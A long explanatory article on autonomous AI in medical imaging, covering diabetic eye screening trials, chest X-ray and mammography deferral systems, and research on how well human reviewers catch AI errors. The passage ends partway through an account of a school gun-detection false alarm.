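In 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system in any field of medicine that American regulators allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. The software reads retinal photographs in a family doctor's practice and reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the retina at the back of the eye. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend, according to *Pivotal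 trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which reports a test of the software.

### The trial of IDx-DR

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten practices in 2017. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. If the software judged the pictures too poor to read, the staff could make up to three attempts, then widen the patient's pupils with drops and make up to three more.

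Expert photographers also took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these by majority vote, without knowing the software's output. The table shows the results for the 852 people with a complete expert grading. "Disease" here means retinopathy that is more than mild, or swelling at the centre of the retina.

| Software's result | Disease | No disease | What the patient needs next |
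|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 | A specialist's examination |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 | Another screening in a year |
| Pictures too poor | 10 | 23 | An eye examination by other means |

The software produced a result for 96.1% of these patients, though nearly a quarter of them needed the drops. Abràmoff and colleagues report a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. These differ slightly from the raw counts because they come from a statistical model, which corrects the specificity for the extra high-risk patients the trial recruited. The goals were 85% and 82.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the goal, and the formal test only had to rule out 75%. IDx, the company that makes the software, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor prevented it from accessing the software or the results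 until the end.

An almost identical version had caught 97% of cases in a laboratory test in which the experts judged the same pictures as the software. In the trial, the experts' pictures covered more than twice as much of the retina, so some of the disease they found may have been outside the pictures the software analyzed.

### A visit for a false alarm, a year for a miss

Excluding the extra high-risk recruits, 97 of 500 patients had the disease, or 19%. If 1,000 such patients had readable images, the software would refer about 244, including 75 without the disease, and clear 756, including 25 with it.

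A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist, who examines the eyes before treating them, so it shouldn't lead to unnecessary treatment. A missed patient goes home with a wrong all-clear, but American guidelines recommend yearly screening for people with no disease or only mild disease, so the software can check again a year later, when the damage may be worse and easier to detect. The software flagged all 16 people in the trial who had the most advanced form. However, it missed four of the 51 whose disease already threatened their sight, and for them a year is a long delay.

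The next screening also helps only if the patient turns up. If half of the 25 missed patients return on time, about 12 will wait longer than a year. Referrals depend on attendance too. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda that randomly assigned 275 referred patients to hear the AI's result immediately or to wait for a human grader's. Even among those who heard immediately, only 51.5% went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of the others.

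Whether patients attend a screening can matter more than how accurate it is. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports a trial with young Americans in which everyone offered AI screening during a diabetes appointment completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye clinic had an examination. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64% saw a specialist. As a rough illustration, suppose 100 people have diabetic eye disease. If 22 of them visit a specialist who never misses a case, 22 cases are found. If all 100 have an AI test that catches 87 cases, and 64% of those people follow up, about 56 reach a specialist.

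IDx-DR is also limited to looking for diabetic damage. In the trial, it did not flag six of the 11 people with a sign of possible glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with signs of possible macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma. They point out that the evidence for screening everyone for these diseases is weaker. Even so, patients need to know that a "not detected" result doesn't mean their eyes are healthy.

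### Too dark to read

IDx-DR's trial allowed up to six attempts at each patient's pictures, but clinics in Thailand had less time. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were trying out Google's software for the same disease. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses had been sending photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait up to ten weeks for a result, while the software could in principle give one in under ten minutes.

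The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Its designers had trained it on high-quality scans and, to keep its answers accurate, set it to reject images below a certain quality. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and sometimes spent time retaking or editing rejected pictures. Each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload to the remote computers that ran the software, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

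At first, patients whose images were unreadable, for example because they were too dark, had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. That trip is hard for someone who has no car or would lose a day's pay. The nurses were frustrated because they thought some of the rejected images showed healthy eyes. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral would take time and money. Those patients also missed the chance to get a quick result.

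The clinics couldn't safely treat unreadable images as normal. In the IDx-DR trial, 10 of the 33 people whose images were too poor to read had the disease the system screens for, a slightly higher share than among the other participants. Cataracts make the retina harder to photograph, so patients who have them are also more likely to have their images rejected.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the researchers changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed each unreadable image alongside the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. Suppose the software rejects the images of 200 patients, and a trip to the hospital costs each of them $20 in fares and lost wages. Sending them all costs $4,000. If a specialist first checks the images for $2 each and can clear half of the patients, the total falls to $2,400.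 But a clinic that counts only its own spending would see $400 in new expenses and no savings. An operator who uses Chow's rule to decide how often the software should decline to judge an image must therefore include patients' costs in the cost of a check.

Photographs taken in American primary care can be just as bad. MDedge reports a comparison in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were unreadable, against 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the primary care pictures, while the specialty clinics had a photographer trained in eye imaging.

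### Results since the trials

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The software caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases. Regional specialists also read every image as a safety measure, so the study didn't test what happens when nobody else looks. Almost a third of the patients (31.5%) were referred, some because of unreadable images or poor eyesight.

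Google's software has since screened more than 600,000 patients in India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537. The software correctly identified 97.0% of severe or worse cases and graded the rest as moderate rather than healthy, so Brant and colleagues count no clinically important misses of severe disease. Many of them work for Google, and a sample of under 1% could easily include no examples of a rare failure. Still, this is better evidence than a trial conducted before the software went into use.

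Competing products differ most in how often they flag healthy patients. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) describes a test of eight systems on 201,438 screening visits in London. The systems caught between 95.8% and 99.5% of the most advanced cases, compared with 96.4% for the human graders who normally look at images first. But they wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of healthy patients. England screens 2.2 million people a year, and about 65% have no retinopathy. At those rates, the systems would raise between about 62,000 and 880,000 false alarms a year among people without the disease.

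In the English studies, people graded every image that the software flagged, so a false alarm took up a grader's time instead of sending a patient on an unnecessary trip. The software's decision would be final only for the images it cleared, except for a sample that people rechecked. The share of visits needing no human grading would be 77% with the best system and 26% with the worst. Retinal Physician supports this arrangement for established screening programmes, though few have adopted it widely.

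### Chest X-rays with nothing to report

Chest X-ray software could divide the work similarly, by reporting only the scans it judges normal and leaving the rest to radiologists. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) puts the share of abnormal scans in preventive screening at 1% to 20%, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal ones.

To avoid passing a diseased patient as healthy, developers set the threshold so that the software reports a scan as normal only when it is very confident. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite studies in which such software caught more than 99% of abnormal scans but recognised only 28% to 67% of the normal ones. The table shows what this would mean for 1,000 scans if the software missed exactly 1% of the abnormal ones:

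| Abnormal scans in the 1,000 | Scans reported without a radiologist | Abnormal scans among them |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 226 to 538 | 2 |
| 500 | 145 to 340 | 5 |

A hospital with many sick patients would therefore save less work and miss more abnormal scans than a screening programme using the same software. How much a miss matters depends on what the scan shows, which can be anything from an old scar to a tumour.

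The workload figures also depend on what counts as a normal scan, and Nash and colleagues say there is no agreed definition. If a healed rib fracture makes a scan count as abnormal, the software can clear fewer scans. If it doesn't, someone has to decide which other harmless changes the software may ignore.

A miss on a chest X-ray is also harder to correct than one in diabetic eye screening, because most people who have an X-ray for a cough have no appointment for another one next year. The main fallback is the doctor who ordered the X-ray, and Nash and colleagues propose letting that doctor ask for a radiologist's opinion. The doctor has information that the software may lack, such as that the patient is a lifelong smoker who is coughing and losing weight. Such a patient may need a CT scan even if the X-ray really is normal, but a busy doctor may see the word "normal" and not investigate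 further.

As of April 2026, British rules didn't allow software to report medical images on its own. Regulations on medical radiation required a human to sign off every report, and data protection law gave patients a right to opt out of important decisions made by software alone. In the European Union, Oxipit's software has a CE mark, so it can be sold to report chest X-rays on its own when they show no abnormality. Nash and colleagues, who are mostly British doctors and researchers, want regulators and professional bodies to agree on safety standards so that the UK could change its rules.

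### Learning when to hand over

A hospital can divide images between an AI and clinicians by something other than whether they look normal. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a program that learns from past cases when to use an AI's reading and when to defer to clinicians. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the work in 2023. Unlike learning-to-defer methods that train the classifier together with the part that decides when to defer, CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and needs only its confidence scores. This suits hospitals, which usually can't alter an approved product.

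For each past case, CoDoC receives the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. Suppose a mammogram's score is below the AI's threshold, so the AI alone would clear the woman. Handing such cases to clinicians means that they catch some cancers but also raise some false alarms. If λ is the weight given to sensitivity, from 0 to 1, CoDoC should defer when

λ × (share of all cancers that have this score and that clinicians catch) > (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy women who have this score and whom clinicians recall).

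For example, suppose that among women with scores between 0.3 and 0.4, clinicians would catch 4% of all cancers and wrongly recall 1% of all healthy women. With λ at 0.5, the weighted figures are 2% and 0.5%, so CoDoC defers to clinicians. With λ at 0.1, they are 0.4% and 0.9%, so the AI clears these women itself. Above the threshold, CoDoC weighs the false alarms that clinicians would dismiss against the cancers they would also dismiss. It also smooths the figures across neighbouring scores, because a hospital's data may include only a few dozen cancers.

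Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on records of 25,856 women from two English screening centres. Compared with ordinary double reading, it found about the same share of cancers and raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9%, which removes about a fifth of the false alarms, although the figure in the paper's summary is 25%. Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, so no radiologist would have looked at the mammograms of roughly two women in three.

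They also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in Bangladesh. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of them. For the two most accurate, no rule based on the confidence score could have helped much, even one fitted to the test answers, because those systems did much better than the radiologists who would have taken over the cases.

All of these results come from old records. The radiologists had read the mammograms as part of their normal work, and they might do better or worse if a machine sent them only the difficult third. Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped develop CoDoC, describes the setting as "hypothetical". Showing a clinical benefit still requires a trial in which CoDoC decides who reads real patients' images.

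### Who answers for a miss?

The case for removing the clinician is strongest where patients would otherwise face a long delay or not be examined at all. Nash and colleagues report that about 330,000 X-rays in the UK had been waiting more than 30 days for a report, and that the country has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. Clinicians also miss disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of the diabetic disease that expert graders found in photographs.

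But a clinician who looks at an image can notice things the software isn't designed to detect, and regular comparisons between radiologists also reveal mistakes. If no radiologist reads the normal scans, a hospital has to have someone recheck a sample of them. Nash and colleagues also worry that radiologists who see mostly abnormal scans will tire faster and lose confidence in recognising a normal one, and that trainees won't learn to recognise one at all. They suggest mixing some normal scans back into the workload, which would use up part of the time saved.

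Patients may also object. In a survey by the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% supported letting it work autonomously.

It is also unclear who should compensate a patient whose disease the software misses. The instructions for most commercial radiology software make the clinician responsible for every decision, which makes little sense if no clinician saw the image. Some people would hold the manufacturer liable, and others the hospital that chose the product. Nash and colleagues say there is no established framework for liability and expect courts to settle part of the question.

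For autonomous eye screening, the manufacturer accepts liability by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. Liability gives the company a good reason to avoid misses, but it doesn't pay for false alarms. It could therefore protect itself by setting a low referral threshold and referring more healthy people, who would have to pay for the journey. A clinic that signs such a contract should therefore set a limit on false alarms and unreadable images.

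## How good are people at catching the machine's mistakes?

A hospital that keeps a clinician in the process expects the clinician to catch the software's mistakes. In experiments, radiologists often miss them, although they also disregard a good deal of correct advice. Reviewers do better when they have information the software doesn't have, and worse when its mistakes are rare.

### Deliberately wrong advice

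Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

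A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature of an artery as a possible aneurysm. The table shows the results of both experiments.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Harmless brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, with a false AI alarm |
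|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

Even very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms for which the machine's suggestion was wrong. In the formula for escaped errors, *m* would be about 55% for them and 80% for the least experienced.

Those figures probably overstate the harm that wrong suggestions do, because they compare performance with wrong suggestions to performance with right ones, which may have helped. The brain-scan experiment compared reading scans with false alarms to reading them without AI, and the false alarms didn't sway the most experienced readers. But that group seems to have had only three people, and an expert will have seen many harmless arteries of the kind the AI marked.

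*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and wrong on 12 of 40 images. Users of a real product would see fewer bad suggestions, but they would also have less reason to watch for them.

Software can also lead people to drop a correct suspicion. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists double-read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Six weeks later they read the images again, this time with AI scores and marks.

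With AI, the radiologists found 284 of the 379 cancers, compared with 307 without it. They found 16 that they had missed without AI, but missed 39 that they had found without it. False alarms fell from 124 to 53. Individual readers changed a verdict from suspicious to clear 168 times and from clear to suspicious only six times. The AI's threshold was meant for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists moved towards its higher bar for flagging a case. In ordinary screening, the drop in false alarms might justify the extra missed cancers. Average reading time also fell, from 21 seconds to 13, though some of that may be due to practice, because the session with AI always came second.

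### Good advice that people underuse

Radiologists in another experiment gave the AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays from 324 patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the AI's probability for each finding, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five senior specialists, which is a reasonable standard but not proof of disease.

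The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists combined the two opinions. The model uses odds, the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The version that fitted best was roughly

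log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(radiologist's own odds) + 0.26 × log(AI's odds / odds before anyone looks).

Someone who combined two independent opinions perfectly would give each a weight of 1. Suppose a fifth of all patients have the disease, the radiologist thinks this patient has a 50% chance of it, and the AI's estimate is 5%. Giving the AI's estimate a weight of 1 would lower the radiologist's estimate to 17%, while a weight of 0.26 would lower it only to 40%.

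The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious, an AI that reacts to the same shadow adds little, but the radiologists counted such evidence twice. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, whereas a perfect judge would have lowered them.

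Distrust of the AI doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low weight, since only 16% of the radiologists thought it was inaccurate. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) traced similar behaviour more to people's overconfidence in their own judgement than to doubts about the AI. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds that people underweight AI recommendations.

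These results are compatible with the mammogram experiment, because a reviewer can give a machine too little weight overall and still follow it too often when it is wrong. A safety check requires reviewers who can tell when the machine is right and when it is wrong, and neither group of radiologists was good at that.

Trust may also change with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots at first and 12% by the second year. Individual rates varied widely, with some radiologists rejecting half of the flagged clots and others accepting nearly all of them.

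The fall could mean that radiologists had learned when the software was right, or that they had stopped checking carefully. The number of scans each one read per month nearly doubled, which would leave less time to question the software. Patient deaths did not change, which is reassuring, but deaths depend on much besides the reading of one scan. Researchers would have to check how many of the accepted clots were real to tell the two explanations apart.

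### Why rare mistakes are harder to see

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people who keep finding nothing stop looking sooner.

As a machine improves, its mistakes become rarer, so the person reviewing its answers sees longer runs of correct ones and may become worse at spotting a wrong one.

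Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff offered a different explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They ran a similar test with 20 young adults, half of whom could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed without a correction key | Tools missed with a correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

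People who could correct their answers missed no more tools when tools appeared in 2% of searches than when they appeared in 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that searchers often notice a rare target only after they have pressed the key for "nothing there".

The middle column gives an idea of how the rarity of mistakes could affect an operator. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 readings, and the machine gets 10% of them wrong. If the reviewer misses 19% of the mistakes, 190 get through. If a better machine gets only 2% wrong but the reviewer now misses 31% of the mistakes, 62 get through. The company is still better off, but the number that get through falls only to about a third, while the number the machine makes falls to a fifth. If the company had assumed the reviewer would stay equally alert, it would have expected only 38 to get through.

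Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their result, or Wolfe's, applied to radiologists. Airport screeners spend three to five seconds on a bag, but radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so they are less likely to press a key too soon. Fleck and Mitroff also cited a laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues in which the frequency of disease had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected it.

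Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists at work. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 breast specialists, slowly enough that cancers made up about 1% of the images. The specialists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Later, six of them read the same 100 images in one laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed at work were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

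The two sessions differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on the result. Evans and colleagues point out that this should have made them less careful, not more. A test in which only the number of cancers differed would be almost impossible, since radiologists would notice at once if half their real patients had cancer.

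Gur's result may be less contradictory than it looks. Gur measured how well radiologists could tell diseased images from healthy ones overall. That ability can stay the same while their threshold for raising an alarm changes, and a later analysis of Gur's data found a change in confidence that fits this explanation. Reviewers who rarely see a cancer would then raise fewer false alarms and miss more cancers, just as software does when an operator raises its threshold. In the Evans experiment, the false alarm rate was lower at work, at 20% compared with 27%, though that difference could be due to chance.

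Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found a similar pattern. In the original screening, where few women had cancer, radiologists caught 61% of the 379 cancers and raised six false alarms among the 379 healthy women. In the experiment, where half of the women had cancer, readers without AI caught 81% but raised 124 false alarms. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the original radiologists were different people and had more information about each woman.

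Software that sorts images by risk will therefore affect its reviewers, because it makes cancers more common in one list and rarer in the other. In the MASAI trial, cancers were extremely rare among the low-scoring mammograms, so reviewers were presumably least ready to see one there.

Reviewers may also miss a rare kind of mistake even when mistakes overall are common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science. A clerk who corrects misread amounts all day could overlook the one invoice with the wrong payee.

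Researchers still disagree about the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for common or rare targets and, as the title indicates, attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right, a correction key would help less in a long, dull shift than it did in an 80-minute experiment, because people can't correct an answer if they never noticed the target.

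### When a pair does worse than one

If people both follow bad advice and underuse good advice, adding a person to a machine could make the result worse. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The differences below are in standard deviations so experiments with different scoring can be compared. A positive number means the pair did better.

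| The pair compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI beat people | −0.54 |

People with AI therefore did better than people without it, but on average they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The last two rows explain most of this. One team ran the same experiment with different tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

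Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. Someone who can't tell real hotel reviews from fake ones has little basis for deciding that the AI has misclassified one. As machines become better than people at more tasks, more of the people who check their output will have the same difficulty.

The averages can't be used to decide whether to keep a reviewer in a particular case. They mostly count all errors equally, but a reviewer who gets a few easy cases wrong might still prevent a disaster. They also come almost entirely from experiments in which the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, which is only one way to divide the work. Three experiments instead gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those pairs did slightly better than whichever of the two was better alone,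 but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Where review clearly helps

Review works best when the reviewer has information that the machine lacks. The best experimental evidence comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who randomly varied whether radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. The history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion, whereas the AI's predictions did not significantly improve them. This modest gain shows that the radiologists judged X-rays better, not that they became better at catching the AI's errors. A police dispatcher who phones to ask whether a car is still wanted also gets information that a photograph can't provide.

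Time also matters, as Fleck and Mitroff's correction key suggests, and so does being able to examine a doubtful case more closely. In colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software marks possible growths on the screen, and the doctor can look again at the marked spot before deciding what to do. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such software raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

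Doctors who remove a growth can learn from the laboratory whether it was an adenoma, so they find out about false alarms but not about growths they never saw. Many reviewers get even less feedback. A person who reviews traffic fines hears about a wrongly approved fine only if the driver complains, and never hears about a wrongly rejected one.

These settings differ in many ways at once, so we can't tell from comparing them how much each advantage contributes. Given these differences, though, a reviewer who works well in a clinic may not work equally well at a screen with a new image every four seconds.

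### Do reviewers lose their skill?

Reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes only if they can still do the job without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied whether doctors lost skill at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so doctors who had become used to it still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI during about three months before its introduction with those done during about three months after.

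| Period | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors found fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support.

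But other things changed besides the doctors' habits. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, which raised the number of examinations from 795 to 1,382. The patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. The doctors may also have been rushing, but nobody had recorded how long they spent examining each bowel.

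The bottom row of the table is a further reason for doubt, because even with AI on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they had it. The software helped in 20 trials, so it should have made up for some loss of skill, and part of the fall may come from the patients or the workload. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already slipped.

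Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if chance had raised some of those starting rates. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, found per examination hardly changed. The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it doesn't establish that doctors lost a skill in three months.

In a study by Okumura and colleagues, however, detection without the software did not decline after the software came into use. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study, treats the result as reassuring.

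### Which remedies work?

In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, letting searchers go back and change an answer cut misses of the rarest targets from 31% to 10%. The experiment was small and tested students searching for tools, but an undo button is easy to add. There is less evidence for limiting reviewers' pace. When Wolfe's group penalised searchers for answering too fast, miss rates stayed high. Fleck and Mitroff suspect that some searchers just waited before they started looking. Operators should still avoid quotas that force people to rush, but keeping every image on the screen for ten seconds won't ensure that reviewers look at it.

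There is also some evidence that feedback on known cases helps. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce misses of rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, though false alarms also rose. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattering known targets through the search and giving feedback on them reduced misses, but mainly for targets of the same kind. A clerk who practises on misread amounts may therefore get no better at spotting wrong names.

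A second reviewer helps if that person judges independently. Double reading finds extra breast cancers this way, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test images into the workload was no more sensitive than having two people screen each case. But in Wolfe's experiments, pairs who searched together did not find more rare targets. A second person who has seen the same advice is also likely to share the first one's mistakes. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, both readers saw the same AI output, and the pairs still missed 39 cancers they had found before.

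Many designers recommend that people record a judgement before they see the machine's. The best real-world example is the German study PRAIM, in which radiologists saw an alert only after they had called an image normal. They accepted many alerts and rejected many others. PRAIM didn't compare this with showing the alert first. Agarwal and colleagues had 35 radiologists judge 50 X-rays without AI and then again with it, and found no evidence that the order affected the quality of the diagnoses. Recording a judgement first may not stop people from abandoning a right answer, but it does show how often they do.

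Hiding the machine's score looks more promising when the score is uncertain, because that is when showing it did harm in the chest X-ray experiment. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should judge each X-ray for one type of finding, cloudy areas in the lung. Even if a miss were extremely expensive, the AI alone would handle about half of the cases, and radiologists who couldn't see its prediction would handle most of the rest. Compared with radiologists working alone, this would reduce costly errors and save $4.90 of the roughly $10 that each reading costs. Nobody has tried this on real patients in that study's setting, and no one would review the cases left to the AI.

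Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's fact-checking experiment led them to almost the same division of work, except that they would show people the AI's prediction on doubtful cases. Showing it added a negligible benefit, so which cases go to a person may matter more than what that person sees.

Explanations have helped less than hoped so far. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. Highlighting regions of the image didn't prevent the mistakes described above either. The Swedish radiologists could see the highlights when they dismissed 39 cancers, and inexperienced readers of brain scans followed marks on harmless arteries. A few designs could still work well, since the Vaccaro result is an average over many experiments, and marks do save time by showing people where to look.

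Warning people that a system is unreliable may not be enough to make them catch its mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound staff, describes research in which clinicians who had been given this warning still followed wrong advice about chest X-rays.

Researchers sometimes recommend safeguards they haven't tested. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that Dratsch recommends showing users the probability of each answer, teaching them how the system reaches its answers, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw probabilities and had training on the AI, but they still misused it. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the AI's effect. However, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivation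 can reduce misses of rare targets, so money may be the wrong way to motivate reviewers.

Rotating people between duties has also been recommended more than tested. It should help if Dewis and colleagues are right about mind wandering, since a change of task may restore attention. Short breaks don't seem to be enough. Fleck and Mitroff prompted their searchers to take a break after every 200 pictures and warned them against answering "nothing there" automatically, but those without a correction key still missed 31% of the rarest targets.

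## Why do people come to harm even when a check exists?

A reviewer can catch a machine's mistake and still fail to prevent the harm. In October 2025, school safety staff in Baltimore County, Maryland, took about two minutes to see that a student's supposed gun was not a gun. Police still pointed guns at him because the person who reported him didn't know the staff's conclusion. Other checks fail because they rely on the same resemblance that misled the machine, or because they leave a person only seconds to act.

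### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security-camera images for guns. When it finds a possible gun, someone at the company looks at the image and decides whether to forward it. The school district's safety staff then either cancel the alert or confirm it and call the police. Principals and some police officers also receive the alert, but only for information.

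On the evening of 20 October, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting for a lift outside Kenwood High School with a packet of Doritos. Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025). The 7:21 entry comes from a lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
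| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7:21 pm | Dispatchers send officers |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

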